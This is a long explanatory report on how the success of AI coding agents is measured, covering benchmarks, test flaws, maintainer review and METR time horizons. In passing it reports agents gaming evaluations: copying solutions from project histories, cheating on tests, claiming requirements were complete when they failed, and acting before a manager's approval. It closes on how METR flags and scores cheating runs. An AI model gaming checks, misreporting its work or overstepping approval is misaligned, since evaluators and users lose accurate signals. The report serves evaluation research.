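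Users may also give up. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) uses a simulated user to replay recorded sessions with new agents. It distinguishes between a request that the user drops because it no longer applies and one that the user abandons because the agent is making no progress. In either case, the transcript may show only that the user stopped responding. Anthropic's measure counts a session as abandoned only if it failed and nobody wrote any code, so it excludes a user who leaves after the agent has written 200 useless lines.

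The rule can also count good work as a failure if the judge mistakes a new request for a correction. Wang and colleagues told their model to distinguish the two. "Use DESC not ASC" is a correction to how a list is sorted, while a new constraint is a change of direction. In the segments they analysed, there were 3,037 changes of direction and 1,088 corrections. A judge that counted every change of direction as a correction would report nearly four times as many corrections as there were.

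Some users also correct the agent more than others. Baumann and colleagues found that the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and corrects the agent's output meticulously. Anthropic's study treated a tendency to correct Claude as one sign of expertise. Under a rule that forbids corrections, experts would therefore probably have a lower success rate than novices, at least on similar tasks, even though they have the highest rate of verified success.

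There are still good reasons to use the rule. A model can apply it to any transcript without running the code or waiting months to see whether the code survives. It also covers all the work, including explanations and plans that leave nothing to test, whereas Wang and colleagues had later outcomes for only a few per cent of their segments. And it reflects what the user wanted. Code can pass every test and still solve the wrong problem, and the user is usually the first to notice. Corrections also take up engineers' attention, so counting them helps a company measure how much attention an agent requires.

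### Combining success with the help it took

An evaluator can reduce the score according to how much help the agent needed, instead of failing every session that contains a correction. Kim and colleagues multiply the share of goals that an agent meets by (r + 1)/(s + 1), where r is the number of messages the real user sent after the opening request and s is the number the simulated user had to send. Suppose an agent meets 80% of the goals in a session where the real user sent five messages. If the simulated user also sends five, the score is 0.80. With nine messages it falls to 0.48, and with three it rises to 1.20. The score is useful for ranking agents, but it isn't a success rate because it can exceed 1.

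The simulated user has the same initial goals for every agent, which makes the number of messages easier to compare than in ordinary sessions. But in about half of the replays the researchers checked for errors, its messages included requests for extra work that the real user had never made.

A score that covers more than task success can hide whether the agent finished the task. The grading instructions in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) sensibly give test output, code changes and commits more weight than unsupported claims in the conversation. But the single score from 0 to 100 also covers efficiency, code quality and how well the agent communicates. A score of 70 could mean that the agent reached a correct solution inefficiently, or that it was pleasant and efficient but left part of the job undone.

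*SWE-Together* (2026) scores whether the final code meets the user's requirements and separately counts explicit corrections, with a smaller weight for gentle nudges. The results can therefore show that two agents wrote equally correct code but needed different amounts of steering. A company could do something similar with real sessions by publishing the five counts from the invented example, so that readers could calculate the success rate under whichever rule suited their purpose.

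## Scoring fixed tasks with tests, rubrics and maintainers

On a benchmark, evaluators can set the rule for success before any agent starts and apply it identically to every attempt, so they don't have to guess what a user's silence meant. But they do have to anticipate what a good solution will look like. Most coding benchmarks have scored solutions with tests that the agent never sees.

### How hidden tests score a change

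SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from twelve projects, according to Epoch AI. The people who build and run a benchmark of this kind go through roughly these steps:

1. They find a change that a project accepted, that fixed a reported bug, and that also added or altered tests.
2. They restore the project's code to its state just before that change.
3. They give the agent this code and the bug report, but not the new tests or the human fix.
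4. The agent edits the code until it decides that it has finished.
5. They run the hidden tests on the result. Some of these failed before the human fix and passed after it (fail-to-pass tests). Others passed both times, and reveal whether the agent has broken something that used to work.
6. The attempt succeeds only if every test in both groups passes.

For the broken export button, a fail-to-pass test might click the button and check that a file appears. But the original developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, not every possible fix.

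Such tests can pass faulty code and fail correct code. If the export test checks only that a file appears, an agent passes even when the file lacks its last row. This is a false positive, a failed attempt marked as a success. If the test instead calls a function by the exact name the human developer chose, an agent that picked another name fails even though its code is good.

Bad attempts that pass and good attempts that fail partly cancel out in the overall score, so the score can be close to the true success rate even when many verdicts are wrong. Let q be the true share of good attempts, a the share of bad attempts that pass, and b the share of good attempts that fail. The measured success rate is then q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a. With q = 60%, a = 20% and b = 10%, the measured rate is 62%, close to the true 60%, even though 14% of the verdicts are wrong. If a better agent raises q to 90% and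 the error rates stay the same, the measured rate rises only to 83%, so a 30-point improvement is measured as 21 points.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix flaws in an older benchmark. By February 2026 it had abandoned SWE-bench Verified, partly because models may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training (contamination). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation after an audit found that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

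The audit covered the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter first checked each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 as suspicious. Two separate reviews then examined those 286. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the project's code, partly to check whether it clarified vague instructions, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five experienced software engineers judged each task before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

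The reviewers sorted the faults into four kinds:

- Some tests insist on details of the solution that the instructions never mentioned.
- Some instructions leave out a requirement that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Some instructions point towards the wrong behaviour.
- Some tests check too little, so incomplete work passes.

Only the last fault mainly helps the agent. The engineers chose it as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Most of the faults therefore appear to penalise good work.

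The reviewers didn't examine the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the share of broken tasks could be higher. An independent audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable, some because the tests required particular class names. This range is compatible with OpenAI's estimate because the audit counted only faults that make a task impossible to pass.

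The audit also makes high scores on the benchmark look suspicious. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, an agent that passed all the sound ones would score 65.9%. To reach 80.3%, it would also have to pass about two in five of the broken ones. If the share of broken tasks is 27.4%, the lower estimate, it would have to pass more than a quarter of them.

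Lenient tests explain some of those passes, and a capable agent may sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the style of the existing code. Other passes may have come from agents that had access to the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The faults can't explain a 57-point rise, since the tasks were just as broken at the start. Agents probably did improve, and that probably accounts for much of the rise, but the final score is a poor estimate of how many such tasks they can do.

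### Test-passing changes that maintainers reject

Even a sound test suite checks only part of what makes a change acceptable. The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide whether to merge a proposed change into the main code, also care whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project.

In August 2025, METR published an early comparison of the two standards, using 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early that year, passed the human developers' tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's changes closely and judged that none could be merged as they stood.

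Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and one had a fault in its main function that the hidden tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a test-passing change, about a third of the time the tasks originally took a developer. So a change that nobody would merge could still contain much of the work. Both projects had unusually high standards, and the agent had only basic tools.

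METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026) describes a larger and better-controlled study. Four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 changes by AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The newest of these models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

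That estimate allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. After this adjustment, the success rate was still about 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by tests.

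Some rejections concerned style, but others concerned code that broke something else or didn't solve the reported problem. The test suites therefore missed functional faults, which they are meant to catch, in addition to not measuring quality. They seemed to fail valid changes only rarely in this sample. Maintainers also examined changes that had failed the tests for 27 of the bug reports, and found a valid one in only one case.

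The agents had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after a maintainer's comments. So METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of mergeable work, and it expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The study is stronger evidence that a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified didn't mean an agent could settle 60% of a project's bug reports without further human work. Maintainers' approval rates also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but METR considers the evidence for this trend weak because the result depends on which models are included.

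### Completing a whole assignment

The bugs in SWE-bench Verified are small. In METR's sample, the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. On larger assignments, the share of tests an agent passes can differ greatly from the share of assignments it finishes.

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gives agents 101 assignments in 101 real code projects. Each takes place in a simulated software company with 26 simulated colleagues, who have different responsibilities and limited knowledge. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent starts with a handover note of about 200 words, while an average of six colleagues hold the requirements it needs. The agent has to find and question these colleagues, reconcile their answers with the company's documents, write the code and hand it over. Hidden tests then score the result.

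The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests. But Opus 5.5 completed only seven of the 101 assignments, and GPT-6 Astra completed eight.

Part of that gap arises because strict rules count an assignment as a success only if the agent meets every requirement. If an assignment had six independent requirements and the agent had a 63% chance of meeting each, it would meet all six only 0.63⁶, or about 6%, of the time. An agent can therefore have a low success rate on long assignments even if it meets most of the requirements.

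However, another result doesn't fit this explanation. When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra the complete requirements at the start, the share of tests passed rose by about 16 points, to roughly 79%. Under the same assumption, the rate of complete success should have risen to about 24%, but it stayed the same. Many assignments therefore seem to contain something the agent gets wrong even when told what to do.

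Xuan traces the failures to agents losing track of requirements. Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements colleagues held, partly because it didn't follow up when a colleague put off a question. Of the requirements that agents reported as complete, 31% failed their tests. Overly strict tests might also have caused some of the failures, as in SWE-Bench Pro. An all-or-nothing rule needs especially careful tests because a single unfair one can fail a whole assignment.

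A similar gap appeared in a test by the payments company Stripe. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports that agents building payment integrations scored 78.1% on average, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

Other simulated workplaces give higher completion rates. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested agents on 56 nine-hour workdays with 15 simulated colleagues. An agent passes only if it meets every responsibility and takes no prohibited action. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, but 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. The result shows that the best agents can meet a strict standard on a long and varied assignment. It doesn't contradict SWE-CoWork, because the work is general office work rather than programming.

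A human baseline also helps in interpreting low figures. *CoworkerBench* (2026), another simulated workplace, gave professionals the agent's tasks, and working alone they completed 6.2% of the workdays in full. They were new to the company and the clock ran at eight times normal speed, so this understates what they could do in their own jobs. Still, without knowing how people do under comparable conditions, a reader can't tell whether a completion rate of 8% means that an agent is far below human level or that the rule is hard for anyone to satisfy.

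*CoworkerBench* also separates technical checks, which an agent can pass on its own, from organisational ones, such as whether it left a decision to the right person. Agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organisational ones. On one day, the best agent rebuilt an advertising schedule correctly but offered the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed. On tasks with both kinds of check, the three strongest configurations had passed every technical check in 79% of their failures, so a grader that looked only at the technical output would have marked most of those failures as successes.

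### Adding maintainers' standards to the tests

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tries to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) presents 150 tasks created by more than 20 maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent over 40 hours on each task. The grading combines several methods.

| What the grader checks | How | The change passes if |
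|---|---|---|
| Whether it works | Hidden tests | All the tests pass |
| Whether it works, on tasks with many valid solutions | A language model adapts the hidden tests to the names and structure the agent chose | The adapted tests pass |
| Whether it builds and follows formatting rules | The project's own commands | The commands run without error |
| Whether the agent's own tests are any good | The grader runs them on the original, faulty code | They fail |
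| Whether it changes only what it needs to | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with a check by a model | It stays within the limits |
| Whether the code is clear and fits the project | A model reviews it against written instructions | Its score reaches a set level |

The second method handles cases where an agent chose a different function name, but a model that rewrites tests could also make a test too lenient. The fourth detects empty tests, because a test that passes on the faulty code has missed the fault.

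Maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, meaning they would reject a change that failed any of them. A change that misses a blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the rubric items it meets. For example, a change that meets items worth 90% of the weight scores 90% if it clears every blocker and zero if it misses one.

In one FrontierCode task, the agent had to create a single helper function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper only for the first line of each long warning and printed the rest directly. The output is identical, so a behavioural test would pass. But if somebody later changed the helper to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each would go there. The maintainer made this a blocker. Another team might well have accepted the code, so a FrontierCode score reflects the standards of particular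 maintainers.

Each task's writer tried to pass it with deliberately bad work, to make the criteria hard to cheat, and also wrote a valid solution unlike the expected one to see whether it would fail. Cognition says the benchmark's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, but elsewhere in the same announcement it gives 81% as the reduction in all misclassifications, including false negatives. Outsiders can't easily check either claim because Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination.

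Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the current version, dated 27 October. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, the tasks include security fixes and performance work, and the criteria give more weight to thoroughness. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Both scored more than 50% on version 1.1. The new version separates models more clearly. Grok 4.7 is now 17 points behind Opus 5.5, up from seven on version 1.1.

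These scores are averages, not success rates. The share of attempts that clear every blocker is at least as high as the average score, and probably higher, because no change can score more than 100%. Opus 5.5's changes therefore met the maintainers' minimum requirements in at least 45.5% of attempts.

### Grading vague requests

FrontierCode grades the finished change, but with a request such as "Make this faster", the agent's explanation can matter as much as its code, and sometimes the best response is to advise against the change. Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues (2026) built 60 tasks around such requests in *sudo L7*. Senior software engineers wrote the tasks, most of which use private code from working products. Ten include a false assumption that the agent should challenge.

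*sudo L7* bases each task's final score on a rubric rather than hidden tests, which would require every valid solution to pass the same test suite. The rubrics have a median of 22 criteria. A model judge reads the agent's transcript, inspects and runs the code, and uses test results as evidence. The judge's input omits the severity rating of each criterion, which the scoring program applies afterwards. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the two most serious classes. *SWE-Together* also uses a judge that can run code.

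Of these 374 decisive criteria, 54% concern something other than whether the code works. An agent can fail for claiming to have run a check that it never ran, or for building a stock-price dashboard without telling the user that the prices are simulated. A test suite would not normally check for either problem.

On 13 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest success rate, at 52.2% of attempts, followed by two other Claude models at 50.6% and 46.1%. The margin of error is at least seven points, so the order of those three is uncertain. GPT-6.1 Sol came next with 33.9%. Heiner and colleagues built every task around a point where a leading model had failed, so these rates probably understate how well agents would do on an ordinary selection of vague requests. Agents also can't get answers to questions during an attempt, whereas a real engineer could ask what "faster" means.

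### Partial credit and thresholds

All-or-nothing scoring gives zero both to an agent that fails at the last step and to one that never starts. On tasks that take hours, this discards most of the information about an agent's progress. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides each of its 46 tasks into subtasks and gives credit for each one. The tasks include repairing a robot's mapping software and reproducing published experiments.

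A program scores each subtask k between 0 and 1, giving r_k, and multiplies this by the subtask's weight w_k. The task's score is

R = Σ w_k r_k / Σ w_k

The weights are equal by default. A subtask can be scored as pass or fail, such as whether a service responds, or by degree, such as how closely a reproduced result matches the original.

The researchers chose to count a score of at least 0.95 as a success. The best model they tested, Grok 4.5, reached that threshold on 13 of the 46 tasks, which gives the headline success rate of 28.3%. On the same 46 runs, its success rate is 19.6% (nine tasks) with a threshold of 1.0, and its average score is 0.51.

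Whether an agent passes the 0.95 threshold also depends on how many subtasks the task is divided into. An agent that misses one subtask scores 0.90 and fails if there are ten equal subtasks, but scores 0.95 and passes if there are twenty. The model Kimi K2.6 passed none of the tasks at this threshold, but it scored 0.94 on one.

Across all 17 models, 50 runs reached 0.95, and another 90 scored between 0.75 and 0.95. If a slightly better model completes the tasks in those 90 runs, the success rate will jump even though the average score rises only a little.

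The 28.3% also doesn't measure the best current agents. Li and colleagues published it on 14 October 2026 but tested no Claude models and no version of GPT-6. With one run on each of 46 tasks, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. The agents had only 90 minutes per task, so some failures may be due to the time limit.

Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a similar benchmark. It has 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another language, and gives agents up to 20 hours for each. The headline figure is the average score over five runs, which avoids an arbitrary threshold. However, an average of 50% could mean that an agent finishes half the tasks or half-finishes all of them.

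Partial credit also assumes that good work on one part of a task makes up for bad work on another, which is wrong for some tasks. An agent that moves a database to a new format but deletes a few thousand customer records might get 90% of the credit, even though nobody would want the result. Blockers handle such cases better because one serious fault cancels all other credit.

### The same two models under different rules

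Several of these benchmarks tested both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so their results show how far a score depends on the benchmark.

| Benchmark and date | What the figure measures | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-CoWork, November 2026 | Share of fail-to-pass tests passed | about 63% | about 63% |
| SWE-CoWork, November 2026 | Assignments completed in full | 8% | 7% |
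| sudo L7, November 2026 | Attempts that meet every decisive criterion | 31.1% | 46.1% |
| FrontierCode 2.0, October 2026 | Weighted score, with zero for missing a blocker | 42.8% | 45.5% |
| *CoworkerBench*, November 2026 | Simulated workdays completed, single run | 50.0% | 47.0% |

Only the first two rows use the same tasks, so the gap of about 55 points between them comes from the choice of measure alone. The other differences come from both the tasks and the scoring rules. The models' ranking also changes. Opus 5.5 leads by 15 points on sudo L7, which gives a lot of weight to honest reporting and questioning the request, while GPT-6 Astra leads slightly on SWE-CoWork's completed assignments and on *CoworkerBench*.

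Newer models can also be far from consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best performer on *CoworkerBench*, completed 68.2% of workdays on a single run. It completed 84% of them in at least one of three runs, but only 50% in all three.

### When nobody can write the test in advance

A hidden test needs an observable result that every good solution will produce and bad ones won't. Fixing the broken export button has such a result. "Make this faster" has a partial one, because a grader can time the program before and after, but the timing doesn't show whether the agent made the code unreadable to save a few milliseconds. A rubric can cover readability if its author thinks of it beforehand.

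People who write benchmark tasks usually know much of the answer. In sudo L7, they give the judge notes on the code that cite particular files and lines. Even if the request is vague to the agent, it isn't open-ended for the person who wrote the rubric. In the open-ended work counted in Anthropic's 76%, by contrast, the engineer doesn't know what the answer looks like either.

In the earlier slow-network example, an evaluator could plant a fault in a test network and check whether the agent finds it. The agent would face a realistic investigation, and the evaluator would already know the cause. When a real network is slow, the evaluator doesn't know the cause and can only specify in advance that the network should become fast again.

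Such a test can pass a wrong solution. For example, a routine upgrade crashed Anthropic's training jobs. If a test had required only that the jobs run without crashing, an agent could have passed by reversing the upgrade, without finding the debugging flag that caused the problem. Whoever wrote the test would have had to foresee that shortcut to rule it out, and an unfamiliar problem may have many others.

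Experts can instead grade the finished work by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. Graders who know the job don't need a complete answer key, because they can recognise weaknesses they hadn't predicted. But another organisation might judge the same work differently.

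Even experts have little to check when an agent proposes what to build next quarter. A rubric could require the proposal to cite usage data, estimate the cost and consider alternatives, but a poor plan could do all of that, and a good one might propose something the rubric's author would never have thought of.

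## Measuring the length of task an agent can finish

Claude Opus 5.5 scores from 7% to about 63%, depending on the benchmark and the scoring rule, but these percentages don't measure how large a task someone could give it. METR's time horizon is meant to measure that in hours. It is the task length, in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts that an agent has a given chance of success, usually 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon has a roughly even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. When it succeeds, it usually takes much less time than the person did.

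### Timing people and fitting the curve

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. To find out how long a task is, METR pays professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which one slow person affects less than the ordinary average. If three people took 1, 4 and 16 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours and the ordinary average is 7.

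METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that converts a task's length into a probability of success. With t for the human time, the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

H is the 50% horizon, because when t equals H the exponent is zero and P is one half. β is the steepness, the amount by which the log-odds of success, ln(P/(1 − P)), fall each time the task doubles in length. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two lowers the log-odds by the same amount as going from ten hours to twenty.

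METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which it reads from the same curve. The log-odds of 80% are ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/β doublings below H.

### A worked example

In February 2026, METR added an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is 1 hour 10 minutes, the 50% horizon is about 10.3 times as long, or 3.36 doublings, so β is 1.39/3.36, or about 0.41. The 50% horizon and β determine the rest of the curve.

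| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

A 48-hour task is two doublings longer than the agent's 12-hour horizon, which puts the log-odds of success at about −0.82 and the success rate at 30%. The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the agent still fails 30% of the time on 3-hour tasks.

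Someone who needs reliability therefore has to give the agent much shorter tasks. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the task length by a factor of ten. Extending the same curve to 99% would give tasks of about 20 seconds, but the curve is surely no longer accurate at that point. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, partly because measuring it would require many very short tasks, which are hard to design and hard to time people on.

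Because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, the horizon is also sensitive to results on the longest tasks. If a new model succeeds on 50% of 48-hour tasks instead of 30%, and β stays the same, its horizon is 48 hours instead of 12, which is four times as long.

An agent that succeeds on 50% of tasks of a given length can still have very different chances of success on individual tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would have helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

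### How reliable the human times are

METR times people who are new to the task, as a freelancer or recent hire would be. METR therefore thinks its times probably overstate how long the task would take an expert who does such work every day. An engineer who knows the code may finish a "12-hour task" in an afternoon.

Another bias works in the opposite direction and lowers the horizons. METR's average leaves out people who tried and failed, so a task that half of them fail looks no longer than one that everybody finishes. A re-analysis from November 2026, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. If the measured times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the horizon for Opus 4.6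 anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

The estimated growth rate changes much less. The doubling time, or how long the best agents' horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. This is expected, because multiplying all the human times by the same factor multiplies every model's horizon by that factor and doesn't affect the growth rate. The re-analysis couldn't test for an error that grows with task length. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

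The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of how hard it is for agents. METR assumes that difficulty for an agent rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 models. The relationship is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an agent than a 2-minute one. Elsewhere it is close to METR's straight line. Difficulty therefore rises much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in human time.

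Early versions of GPT-4 have a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, has a horizon of an hour. Much of that increase was over the easy stretch of task lengths, so it overstates how much the models improved. The more recent growth, from an hour upwards, doesn't have this problem.

### Too few long tasks

By January 2026 the best agents could do most of METR's tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the other 26, which is understandable because paying several experts to spend days on each task is expensive. But the estimates matter most for the best agents, whose horizons depend on the long tasks.

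The new collection of tasks also changed the trend. METR removed 15 tasks and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was faulty. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
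| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is identical partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. In the other two rows, the doubling time is about a fifth shorter with the new set of tasks. METR attributes this to a slightly different spread of difficulty in the new tasks. It had no strict rule for choosing them, so it isn't obvious which set gives the right pace. The choice of starting year makes an even bigger difference.

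The extra tasks made the estimates more precise for a few weeks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times. The interval was wide again for Opus 4.6, running from 5.3 to 66 hours, with an upper end more than five times the estimate.

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the interval became so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. METR needs both tasks an agent can do and tasks it can't to estimate the agent's limit, so this left little to show where Opus 4.6's limit was. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". The top of the interval is about 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about 13 months of progress at the pace METR reported later in the year, one doubling every 3.6 months.

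In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, so horizons quoted in earlier articles may not match its current ones.

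Noisy measurements can still reveal a trend if there are enough of them. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be over 40. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this prediction already looked much too cautious by early March. Cotra didn't take Opus 4.6's measured horizon of 12 hours literally, but the previous record had been about five hours, and the two models were released only two and a half months apart.

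### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published new tasks and results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report covers public models and the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research and development. According to its full title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The new collection includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. With longer tasks, METR could again find work that the best agents fail at. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

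Cotra had given the horizon only a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours, about a working week, by the end of the year. Forty hours is a little over three times the estimate for Opus 4.6. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from that estimate to 40 hours in just over six months, and tenfold in a year.

The new doubling time is about 110 days, which is between METR's January estimates of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. So growth has continued at about the recent pace, and the update is not evidence of a further acceleration. It does make it less likely that agents had merely been exhausting a familiar set of tasks, because their progress should then have slowed once METR added much longer ones.

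### Tasks that need judgement

The new results also include tasks that a program can't grade. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers assessed the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. They did worse than people at this, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review.

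An evaluation can look thorough and be clear, cheap to run and easy to score, yet still measure something nobody needs to know. METR's staff are well placed to notice this because they design evaluations for a living, although their judgments also reflect what METR needs.

Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". These statements are hard to reconcile, because a design that clears the bar should be of some use. Perhaps the best designs were nearly good enough to use, but fixing them would have taken more work than they saved. Either way, models have improved at designing evaluations but are far less dependable at it than at week-long programming tasks.

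It would be difficult to express this improvement as a time horizon, because the method requires a pass or a fail for each attempt and a typical human time for each task. A person can spend an hour or a month designing an evaluation, and the month's work isn't always better. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

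### Shorter horizons on real work

METR warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and results that no program can score. In earlier research, it found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their success rates dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole. It also found a drop of this kind in its study with maintainers.

OpenAI's figures from its own researchers show roughly how large the difference is. In October, the unaided success rate was 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Placing each group at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing a logistic curve through the two points gives a rough 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 18 times as long.

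Two points are very few to fit a curve to, and OpenAI's researchers weren't necessarily all using GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI and METR may also have measured task length differently. If OpenAI estimated the time for somebody who already knew the code, while METR timed newcomers, the same task would count as longer at METR, which might account for a factor of two or three. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the tasks and in what counted as success, since a researcher's task has no prepared instructions and one intervention was enough to disqualify it.

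The gap in growth rate is smaller. By the same method, the March rates of 23% and 13% give a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon on real work therefore grew by a factor of about 2.6 in seven months, doubling every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. The changing mix of work at OpenAI could have raised or lowered this growth estimate.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds larger gaps. The METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam predicted METR's horizons from a general index of model ability instead of using METR's measurements, and because an 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope of the curve. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October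 than the METR trend predicts.

These comparisons are evidence against forecasts that treat METR's horizon as the length of real project an agent can take on, but not against the measurement itself, which METR has never claimed applies to all work. The horizon for a real project is likely to be much shorter than the published one, and how much shorter depends on how messy the project is.

### Counting runs in which the agent cheated

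METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and METR's staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide the scores. By default, METR marks a run with cheating as a failure.

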